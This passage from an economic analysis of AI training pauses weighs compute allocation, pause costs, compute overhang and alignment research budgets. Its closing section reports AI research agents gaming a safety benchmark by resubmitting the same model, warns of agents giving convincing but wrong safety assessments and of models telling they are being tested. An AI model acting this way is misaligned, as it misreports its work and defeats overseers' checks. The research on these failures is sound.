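In the example, about 70 per cent of the compute taken from capability research goes to customers. The customer, filter and non-capability shares each grow by a factor of about 2.7, which keeps them in roughly their old proportions. This is an implicit assumption, and a company might choose a different split.

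Even so, the change would matter for large experiments. At a company that spends $10 billion a quarter on compute, spending on non-capability research would rise from $400 million to $1.1 billion a quarter. An $800 million frontier rerun would use a little over two months of that budget instead of six.

A training ceiling would free far less compute, because it would stop only the largest runs. Final runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. If a company used 64 per cent of its compute for capability research, and a tenth of that for final runs, stopping every final run would free about 6 per cent of its chips. The company could move those chips straight into smaller capability experiments.

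Switching chips off saves little money. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run. Spread over five years, the building cost is $7.6 billion a year, so an idle data centre would still cost its owner about 90% as much as a busy one.

Some chips might still end up idle. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that if its needs change, it may hold infrastructure poorly suited to them, and Gan suggests that hardware built for training could be an example. Idle training hardware would help alignment researchers, since pretraining experiments need large, closely linked clusters, which might be awkward for serving customers. But Anthropic also describes its chips as interchangeable, so it may have few that are suited only to training.

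### What customers would pay for more compute

How much a pause lowers the cost of an experiment depends mainly on what an extra hour of chip time could earn. Anthropic's paying customers brought in about $6.70 for each dollar of compute that served them. At that rate, the chips for a $16 million experiment could earn roughly $107 million serving customers instead. But in the example above, customers get 2.7 times as much compute as before. If every developer were under the same cap, they would all have far more to sell, and prices would probably fall.

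The effect on revenue depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 per cent. If the elasticity η stays constant:

revenue after ÷ revenue before = (compute after ÷ compute before)^(1 − 1/η)

Gan cites estimates by Demirer and colleagues that put the short-run elasticity just above 1. At exactly 1, selling more compute would bring in no extra revenue. The table shows three possibilities.

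| Demand for the extra compute | Change in revenue under the cap | Sales lost to a $16 million experiment before the cap | Sales lost under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers buy it all at today's price | +168% | $107 million | $107 million |
| η = 2 | +64% | $54 million | $33 million |
| η = 1.1 | +9% | $10 million | $4 million |

The last two columns count only lost sales. Before the cap, the developer could also use the chips for capability research. Gan infers that Anthropic values this use more than the revenue it gives up, because Anthropic keeps compute in research even though it has customers who would buy more. So the true cost before the cap is higher than the table shows. Premise 3 holds in all three rows, as long as regulators do not count the experiment as capability research.

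The cost might not fall much, though. If customers would buy everything at today's price, a developer would still give up over $100 million in sales to run an experiment that uses $16 million of chip time.

Demand may respond more strongly over several years, as customers find new uses for the models. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, conservatively estimates that Anthropic's existing customers increase their spending by 40 per cent a year. But the models kept improving while spending grew, and a pause would slow that improvement.

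### Taking compute from customers or from capability research

In Larsen and Dean's example, the extra compute for safety comes from capability research. A regulator could instead take it from customers. Gan compares the two sources in an allocation model.

The model covers one company over an 18-month takeoff period. At the start, 50 per cent of its compute goes to capability research, 5 per cent to safety research and 45 per cent to customers. Total compute doubles every six months. The pace of capability research follows the same square-root rule as before, and also rises tenfold over the period as better AI models do more of the research.

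Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces the danger from then on. Half of this learning needs no dedicated compute, since a company can learn a good deal from models it already has in use. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share *s*:

speed of learning = ½ + ½ × √(*s* ÷ 5%)

Gan first caps customers' losses at 11.5 per cent of the services they would have had during the takeoff period. Under this cap, safety research's share of compute rises to 14.8 per cent, customers' share falls to 35.2 per cent, and capability research's share stays the same. Safety research then has nearly three times as much compute but progresses only 36 per cent faster.

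One more percentage point of compute for safety could come from capability research or from serving customers. Taking it from capability research delays the end of the takeoff period by 0.11 months, or about three days. It also reduces the danger by 25 per cent more than taking it from customers would, because slower progress leaves more time to learn before each stronger model arrives.

The delay has a cost for customers too. At the end of the period they would get the best models, and capability research would no longer need its half of the chips. If those chips could all go to customers, waiting for them would be expensive. Capability research is the cheaper source, per unit of service that customers lose, only if:

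√(*c* ÷ 35.2%) − 1 < 0.343

*c* is the share of compute that could serve customers once the period ends. The condition holds when *c* is below 63.5 per cent, which Gan calls the funding threshold. If all the freed chips could serve customers, *c* would be 95 per cent and customers should give up the compute. If none could, *c* would stay at 45 per cent and capability research should give up the compute instead.

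The threshold moves a great deal with some assumptions and hardly at all with others:

| Assumption | Funding threshold |
|---|---|
| Main case | 63.5% |
| Capability research starts with 35% of compute | 46.6% |
| Capability research starts with 65% of compute | 97.4% |
| Research pace rises in proportion to compute | 41.1% |
| Research pace varies as compute to the power 0.3 | 98.2% |
| Nine-tenths of safety learning needs no dedicated compute | 116.0% |
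| Customers may lose 34.5% of services | 106.5% |
| Takeoff period lasts 9 months | 60.6% |
| Takeoff period lasts 36 months | 60.9% |

The higher the threshold, the stronger the case for slowing capability research. If the threshold is above 95 per cent, capability research is the cheaper source whatever happens to the freed chips.

In the main case, the best source of extra safety compute changes when capability research starts with more than 64 per cent of compute, which is also its share in Larsen and Dean's example. At Anthropic, at least 73 per cent of compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers, though part of that served free users. Gan concludes from those figures that extra safety compute should come from capability research, which supports the cut Larsen and Dean propose. But the regulator in the model puts the freed compute into safety,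 whereas in Larsen and Dean's example customers gain more than four times as much of it as non-capability research.

Gan also calculates how the division of compute affects the chance of catastrophe in an assumed scenario, starting from the AI Futures Project's figure of 75 per cent at full speed. Keeping safety research's share of compute at 14.8 per cent throughout lowers the chance to about 58 per cent. Concentrating safety research early in the period, with the same effect on customers, lowers it to 51 per cent. If the starting figure is 25 per cent instead, concentrating the research early lowers it to 14 per cent. These figures follow from the assumptions and are not estimates of the real danger.

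The main case assumes that what researchers learn from weak models keeps its full value for stronger ones. This conflicts with premise 1, which requires some questions that researchers cannot answer by studying weak models. When Gan instead assumes that early knowledge loses half its protective value by the end of the period, the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 87 per cent, and a safety share of 14.5 per cent lowers it only to 77 per cent.

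In Gan's model, spillover from safety research to capability matters more than uncertainty about how productive safety research will be. Gan tests a case in which each unit of safety compute also advances capability a fifth as much as a unit of capability research. A regulator who had to fix the shares without knowing about this spillover could end up with a chance of catastrophe 5.9 percentage points higher than one who knew. Without spillover, the other unknowns raise the chance of catastrophe by at most 0.15 points.

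The gap arises because spillover from safety research brings better models sooner. Customers therefore lose less, and a regulator who knew this would require more safety research. Larsen and Dean draw nearly the opposite conclusion, since they count work with any capability benefit as capability research. Pretraining experiments probably have more spillover than most safety work, so they would do better under Gan's approach.

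The model cannot test premise 5, however, because a regulator sets the shares and the company has no aims of its own.

### Paying for chips during a pause

A company that cut its capability research would still have to pay for its chips. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic has committed to at least $475 billion of cloud computing, or as much as $750 billion if chip leases are included. Its income is less certain, because about 80 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by use, and many contracts let customers cut back or leave at short notice.

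Some of the commitments can be ended early. According to the investor site inter.capital, Anthropic's contract with SpaceX is worth $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side can leave with 90 days' notice.

Chips also lose value even when idle, at the 28 per cent a year assumed earlier. A developer that rents its chips pays for this loss through the rent.

Anthropic could probably bear these costs for several years. Mowshowitz gives its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, with an adjusted operating margin of 11 per cent. That implies costs of about $15 billion, including nearly $10 billion for compute. If a pause froze revenue at that level while existing contracts doubled the compute bill, the company would lose about $8 billion a quarter, and the $131 billion it had on hand in October would last four years. The Associated Press puts the proceeds of Anthropic's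 November share sale at $81 billion, though some may have gone to existing shareholders. OpenAI, which was losing about $12 billion a quarter by mid-2026, is less able to absorb such costs.

A company in OpenAI's position would depend on new investment, and investors are paying for growth. Even Anthropic states in its prospectus that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless its AI systems learn to improve themselves. The risk of losing to rivals is a strong reason not to pause alone, but a weaker reason to oppose a general pause, since rivals would have to pause too.

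If a general pause only delayed a company's profits by a year, investors who discount future profits at 10 per cent a year would value those profits about 9 per cent lower. They would lower their valuation of the company further if they expected developers outside the pause to overtake it, or doubted that the pause would ever end.

Investors have so far reacted calmly to short delays. Before its shares began trading, Anthropic disclosed that it had put off pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month to protect its weights from theft. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that the company warned that safety measures could slow it against competitors and affect revenue growth. Its share sale was still the largest initial public offering on record. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*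 (Nolan, 2026) reports that the shares also jumped on news of the six-week delay. This is weak evidence of how investors would react to a pause of a year or more, which could keep the company from selling a better model for much longer.

A pause that applied to every developer could raise profits for a while. In a race, a developer has to replace its best model every few months to keep its customers. If nobody could train a successor, each model would earn money for longer. The developer could then afford alignment experiments, but it would have no new reason to run them.

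Anthropic's leaders would be unusually free to run costly experiments anyway. The company is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance shareholders' returns against the interests of the people its conduct affects. Under the terms in its prospectus, the founders also control 50.1 per cent of the votes on most shareholder matters, so outside investors could not outvote them to stop an experiment.

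### Better algorithms and the compute overhang

Engineers who can run a frontier training job might move to alignment experiments, as a few of the more than 100 people Anthropic reassigned in November may do. The same engineers might also look for ways to get more capability out of smaller runs, and critics of size limits expect that to be their main work.

The critics argue that a training ceiling blocks the easiest way to build stronger models but doesn't make developers any less eager to build them. Developers would put their best people to work on algorithms that need less compute and data, or on ways to combine several permitted runs into one larger model. If they succeeded, the ceiling would no longer prevent dangerous models, and small companies with poor security could build them too. The largest developers would find it harder to keep staff once they could no longer offer the largest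 runs, so trade secrets would spread. Meanwhile, new chips would keep arriving. When the pause ended, developers could combine the better algorithms with the extra hardware and make a sudden jump in capability.

Effective compute, which counts both hardware and algorithmic efficiency, could jump after a pause. Suppose developers' compute doubles every six months, as in Gan's model, and better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given capability each year. After a two-year pause, developers would have 16 times the hardware and algorithms four times as efficient, so the first unrestricted run could use 64 times the effective compute of the last run before the pause. Without a pause, developers would have made that increase in several steps, and researchers could have studied the models in between. The six-month doubling time is a fast case, based on the recent growth of Anthropic's compute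 spending.

A ceiling would free few resources for work on algorithms. If final runs take 10 per cent of research compute, moving all of it into experiments gives them 11 per cent more. Under the square-root rule, research then goes about 5 per cent faster. If the pretraining team also added 10 per cent to the number of people working on algorithms, research would speed up by another 5 per cent, according to Greenblatt's model. But developers would lose the help of the models they had not trained. The estimate for Anthropic's six-week delay implies that one new model speeds up research by 5 to 8 per cent, and a long pause would delay several models.

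Better algorithms also take a lot of compute to find. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* includes a guess that researchers would have to work about five times as fast to double the overall pace of AI progress. Anthropic estimates that doubling the pace would take about ten times the speed-up it has already observed. Redwood Research interprets that as around 40 times and considers it far too high.

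Even at the lower figure, researchers would struggle to make up for the lost compute. Under Larsen and Dean's cap, capability research's share of compute falls from 64 to 19 per cent, which cuts the pace of progress to √(19 ÷ 64), or about 54 per cent of normal. If working five times as fast doubles the pace of progress, researchers would have to work about four times as fast to restore the original pace.

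This evidence is about the total compute used for experiments and does not show that individual experiments have to be large. The K2 Team chose its learning rate using small models, though it could not simply pick the data mix that did best in them. Under a ceiling, developers could keep finding improvements in small models, but they could not check which ones worked at frontier size until the pause ended.

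A cap would therefore slow work on algorithms more than a ceiling would, but it would do less about hardware. In the two-year example, algorithms improving at 54 per cent of their usual pace would become about twice as efficient instead of four times. Developers would still have 16 times the chips, so the jump would be about 34 times. Regulators could spread out the jump by raising the limit in steps.

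Gan notes that a company with no use for its freed compute would eventually build less, but contracts that run for years would delay this. If customers wanted the compute, developers would have good reason to keep buying chips. High demand would thus make a pause easier to afford but leave a bigger overhang when it ended.

A faster rise in capability after a pause is not necessarily more dangerous. Gan separates the danger that builds up each month people use a model from the danger that comes with each gain in capability. Developers with an overhang pass through the dangerous levels of capability more quickly, so the monthly danger has less time to build up. In this framework, an early pause can reduce total danger even if nobody learns anything during it. But researchers would also have less time to learn from each model before the next one arrived.

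The expected length of the pause also affects premise 5. A developer that expects to resume training in a year will want its next run to be ready, and will assign its best engineers and as much compute as the rules allow to preparing it. A developer has less reason to do this if the pause is long or has no fixed end.

### When a developer would choose a large safety run

The chips for an $800 million frontier rerun could serve customers instead. Under the cap in the example, this would bring in about $200 million if the elasticity of demand is 1.1, $1.6 billion if it is 2, and $5.4 billion if customers would buy everything at today's price. The developer pays for the chips either way, so it would choose the run only if it expected to gain more than it lost in sales and staff time.

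A required minimum of compute for safety research would change this calculation the most, because the company could not sell compute it had to reserve for safety. The rerun would then compete only with other safety work. Anthropic's safety teams had at most $440 million of compute in the third quarter of 2026. If a rule raised their share to 11 per cent of a $10 billion total, they would have to find a use for another $660 million every quarter. Research on finished models needs little compute per person, so large pretraining experiments might be the easiest way to use the extra compute, which would cover 41 runs of 10²⁵ FLOP or most of one frontier rerun.

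The company could also meet the minimum with relabeled capability research, so the minimum needs audits. The company would also need people to design and analyze the experiments, because training 41 models that nobody has time to study would meet the minimum without answering any questions.

A subsidy from a government or charity would cover the difference between what the run costs the developer and what the developer gains from it. If the developer would lose $1.6 billion in sales and expected a benefit of $1 billion, the subsidy would have to be at least $600 million. Gan points to a paper in which the economist Charles Jones asks whether a tax on GPUs, the chips that most developers train on, should fund safety research. A tax of 1 per cent on Anthropic's compute spending would raise about $400 million a year at the third quarter's rate. That would pay for 25 runs of 10²⁵ FLOP at rental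 prices, but it would not cover the $600 million subsidy.

Several developers could share the cost. If three of them equally split the cost of a run that meant $1.6 billion in lost sales, the run would have to be worth about $550 million to each. A pause would also make developers more willing to act alone. In the earlier two-developer example, if a pause removed the loss of 50 from falling behind, each developer would gain 20 by running its experiment, whatever its rival did.

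In practice some of the loss would remain, because developers would still compete for customers. A company that used its chips for an experiment might lose business to a rival that used its chips to offer faster service or lower prices. Sharing a run would also reveal the data mix and training settings to competitors, who could use them as soon as the pause ended.

Finally, a run might pay for itself, most directly if regulators were blocking the developer's next model until it met safety conditions. Anthropic's revenue was about $5.6 billion a month in the third quarter. If its next model added 10 per cent to that, getting permission three months earlier would bring in about $1.7 billion, slightly more than the $1.6 billion in lost sales. If the pause had a fixed length, no result could end it sooner, and the developer would have to earn its return from a safer product or from spillover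 into its next model. The more spillover it expected, the harder it would be to persuade regulators that the run was safety research.

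## What alignment research could and could not do during a pause

If a developer were allowed to run pretraining experiments during a pause and wanted to, how much it could learn would depend on its budget and staff, the length of the pause and the models it already had.

### What a tenth of the budget buys

Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024. A developer with that annual budget could spend $250 million on pretraining experiments over six months by giving them a tenth of it. At the central rates, this would buy 15 runs of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 6,700 runs of the size that Tice and colleagues used. It would not cover one frontier run, which costs $800 million, or a second one for comparison.

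Fifteen runs would be enough for one careful experiment that trained five versions of a model three times each. If trial and failed runs tripled the cost, as they may have done for O'Brien and colleagues, the money would cover only five runs. The developer could instead spend $80 million to repeat the last tenth of its latest frontier run with a change, compare the result with the original model, and still have $170 million for smaller models.

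Budgets have grown since 2024. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI spent $34bn on AI last year, says Financial Times* (2026) puts OpenAI's research and development costs for 2025 at about $19 billion, including salaries as well as chips. If 73 per cent of Anthropic's compute spending in the third quarter of 2026 is again counted as research, its research compute spending comes to about $29 billion a year. The table repeats the calculation with these figures as upper limits.

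| Yearly research budget | A tenth for six months | Runs of 2.3 × 10²² FLOP | Runs of 10²⁵ FLOP | Runs of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024: $5 billion | $250 million | 6,700 | 15 | none |
| OpenAI, 2025: up to $19 billion | $950 million | 25,000 | 59 | 1 |
| Anthropic, late 2026: up to $29 billion | $1.46 billion | 39,000 | 91 | 1 |

Two frontier runs would cost $1.6 billion, slightly more than even the largest budget. A company of Anthropic's size could pay for one run and compare the resulting model with its latest one.

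### The falling price of an old frontier run

During a pause, the last frontier run stays the largest, and the price of repeating it falls as chips improve.

The speed of the fall is uncertain. The depreciation rate used earlier puts it at 28 per cent a year. In the 2023 essay *AI pause will likely backfire*, the AI researcher Nora Belrose uses a slower rate, with performance per dollar doubling every 2.5 years, as it did from 2006 to 2021. The last column of the table adds the earlier assumption that better algorithms each year halve the compute needed for a given ability.

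| Years into the pause | Exact rerun, 28% cheaper a year | Exact rerun, Belrose's rate | New model of the same ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $800 million | $800 million | $800 million |
| 1 | $576 million | $606 million | $288 million |
| 2 | $415 million | $459 million | $104 million |
| 3 | $299 million | $348 million | $37 million |
| 4 | $215 million | $264 million | $13 million |

A developer with the 2024 budget would have $500 million a year for these experiments. It could afford one rerun a year by the third year of the pause, and two matched runs in one year after roughly three and a half to four years. A six-month pause would make almost no difference, because the price of a run would fall by only about 15 per cent.

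The last column does not apply to an exact rerun, because a new algorithm would be a second difference between the two models. Researchers could avoid this problem by training both versions with the new algorithm, which would cost about $75 million after three years. But the cost would fall more slowly if the pause restricted research on algorithms.

### Time, staff and access

Researchers can more easily use money to run experiments in parallel than to finish a sequence of them sooner. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes 90 days on about 3,700 H800 chips. Adding chips shortens the run only up to a point, because each training step starts from the result of the previous one.

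Suppose a frontier-sized experiment takes two months to prepare, three to train, and one to post-train and test. A six-month pause would then leave time for one experiment and no follow-up, while a three-year pause would leave time for six in sequence. Training a model the size of Tice and colleagues' model takes about three days on 256 chips, so a team working at that size could change its plans every week or two.

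The large runs also need experienced engineers. If, for illustration, each of the 15 runs occupied four engineers for three months, the programme would need 30 for the full six months. A frontier developer could probably find them if the pause had stopped its own large runs, but few universities could. For the small models, the developer would lack people to study the results. The 6,700 runs would make about 1,700 comparisons of four models each. If each comparison took a researcher a month, the developer would need 280 researchers over the six months.

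Outside researchers could do some of this work, but to branch from a frontier run they would need a saved copy of the model, the training data and settings, and code that works on the developer's cluster. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor published measurements, but their job does not include running their own experiments. Lifland supports Amodei's proposal to require all frontier developers to give evaluators similar access.

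Wider access also makes theft easier. To reduce that risk, a developer could have its own engineers run experiments designed by outsiders and share only the results. The outsiders would then have to trust the developer to run the experiments as designed.

### Whether researchers need newer models

Researchers disagree about whether they could make progress without new frontier models. Belrose argues that alignment improves through feedback, as researchers see a model misbehave, try a correction and check whether it worked. A pause in 2023 would have limited them to GPT-4 and weaker models, which Belrose thought developers could already align fairly well.

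Belrose's evidence comes from the period before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. Alignment researchers had no general-purpose model to study, so they worked mostly on theory and toy experiments. Belrose thinks this work achieved very little and spread some misleading ideas. Belrose predicts that a pause would bring another "winter", in which false but plausible theories survive because nobody can test them.

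The comparison with 2020 is rather weak, because researchers in a pause would keep every existing model. *We're not ready*, another post from 2023, argued that people could already learn "a huge amount" about alignment from the best models of the time, which its author had not believed a few years earlier. Today's models have also given researchers plenty of failures to work on, and after the break-ins by OpenAI's agents, it is hard to argue that developers have finished aligning them.

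Belrose's argument is stronger for behaviour that existing models do not show. If the 2023 letter had led to a lasting pause, Højmark and Newman could not have found GLM-5.3 reasoning about its own training. A pause now could similarly prevent researchers from finding problems in the next generation of models.

Researchers at MIRI think the field already has more to explain than it can handle. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that developers are on course to build superintelligence with "little to no understanding" of how their systems work. It proposes a halt until researchers have good grounds for confidence, which could take decades. Lifland also thinks time is the main constraint. He doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence, even if AI speeds up their work.

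Interpretability research could continue during a pause because much of the work on existing models remains to be done. Even in small models built to be easy to understand, Gao and colleagues could fully explain only how the models perform simple tasks. Nobody has explained a frontier model in comparable detail.

Some of the disagreement is about how well findings carry over from one generation of models to the next. Suppose a safety method has a 25 per cent chance of failing each time developers move to a new generation. The chance that it still works after four generations is 0.75⁴, or about 32 per cent, so researchers would have to keep testing it on new models. If research during a pause explained why the method works and cut the chance of failure to 5 per cent, the chance that it still works after four generations would rise to about 81 per cent. Belrose's argument implies that researchers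 can't learn this much without the new models, while the MIRI researchers' case for a halt assumes that it is eventually possible.

A pause would make slow experiments on existing models more useful. At Anthropic's recent pace of releases, a model would be several releases old by the end of a six-month experiment on it. During a pause, the results would still apply to the best model available.

Supporters of a long slowdown disagree about whether researchers need much compute. In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's plan, one commenter called compute "basically useless" for the theoretical research they favoured, and wanted the world to have less of it. The plan would let compute grow while limiting algorithmic progress, which would suit large pretraining experiments. Another commenter preferred to restrict the supply of chips and thought this alone could often gain 15 to 30 years. That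 policy would give researchers much more time to think but fewer chances to pretrain models.

A more recent objection is that a pause would collapse before the research was done. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, an August 2026 post, quotes antra, a contributor at the research group Anima Labs, who calls doing the science during a pause a "pipe dream". Antra argues that governments and companies would have strong reasons to cheat because they could benefit from using AI in secret, and that politics would make a pause almost impossible to end. Antra expects limits on training to last three or four years at most. On the six-month cycle above, three or four years would still allow six to eight frontier-sized experiments in sequence.

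### AI research agents

AI agents could relieve the shortage of researchers. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested agents on ten problems in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours and shared their results. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, scored it on several safety tests and tried again. The rules barred the agents from copying a stronger model's behaviour, and a method failed if it clearly reduced the model's general ability.

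For all ten problems, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a test that the agents had never seen. The gains held when Chen and colleagues applied selected methods to models up to 4.7 times larger. They also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the problems and allowed up to eight hours for each idea. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. They cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the researchers.

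The comparison favoured the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Surprisingly, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction. IFP cites another comparison on an open safety problem, in which Anthropic's models achieved a 97 per cent improvement and two human researchers achieved 23 per cent in a similar amount of time.

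The agents in Chen and colleagues' study changed only post-training, where a failed attempt costs about a dollar of chip time. The table shows what 150 attempts would cost if agents searched for better pretraining methods the same way.

| Type of attempt | Cost of one | Cost of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes of post-training | $1 | $150 |
| A little extra data at the end, as Tice and colleagues tried | under $100 | under $15,000 |
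| Full pretraining, 2.3 × 10²² FLOP | $37,000 | $5.6 million |
| Full pretraining, 10²⁵ FLOP | $16 million | $2.4 billion |

The $250 million budget would cover a search like this for more than 40 problems using small pretrained models, but not for even one problem at 10²⁵ FLOP. For larger runs, researchers have to pick the few most promising experiments in advance.

Current models are not very good at judging proposals for safety research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested them on 92 pairs of AI-written proposals, using the preferences of experienced researchers as the right answers. The best model tested, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for another researcher. Most of the models did about as well as guessing, but with so few pairs each score could be off by about 10 percentage points. A commenter on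 *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) found a similar weakness in the research proposals that models write. It gave six models the literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with papers that researchers published in 2026. The models took up the same topics as the researchers but rarely proposed the same concrete approaches. Experts in a blind review rated the AI proposals lower than the human papers, with the largest gap in chance of success.

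Poor choices matter much more when each run is expensive. If a developer chose each of its 15 large runs from a pair of proposals, a judge who was right 77 per cent of the time would pick the better proposal about 11.6 times, compared with 9 times for a judge who was right 60 per cent of the time. The difference is worth about $41 million in chip time, far more than the cost of having people review every proposal.

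Agents also need a way to measure success. Chen and colleagues point out that their method cannot work on a failure that nobody has built a test for, and that it would be slow for failures that appear only after a model has worked for days. They worry that alignment will therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. A pause would give alignment time to catch up, but it would also delay better research agents.

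In an early trial on a much stronger model, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 design post-training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, which is slightly more capable than Sonnet 5. After 60 hours, the resulting model scored 65 per cent on a safety audit, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. This suggests that developers could hand some routine alignment work to agents even if the agents never improved. Developers would have to check the work for cheating, which Chen and colleagues found in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these cases, an agent had resubmitted the same model, which could score higher by chance.

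Agents' honest mistakes may be harder to catch. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) warns that agents could produce a convincing but wrong assessment of a model's safety without intending any harm. Training rewards agents for work people approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones reviewers miss. An agent might also make a mistake that no person would think to look for, such as giving a file a name from which the model can tell it is being tested.

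Copies of one model are also likely to make the same mistakes, which limits what a developer can learn by running thousands of experiments. If the errors in *n* experiments all have a correlation of ρ with one another, together they are worth only as much as this number of independent experiments:

effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)

Even with a correlation of only 0.1 between them, 6,700 small experiments provide about as much information as 10 independent ones. The developer could learn more from far fewer experiments if several different models and some people designed them independently.
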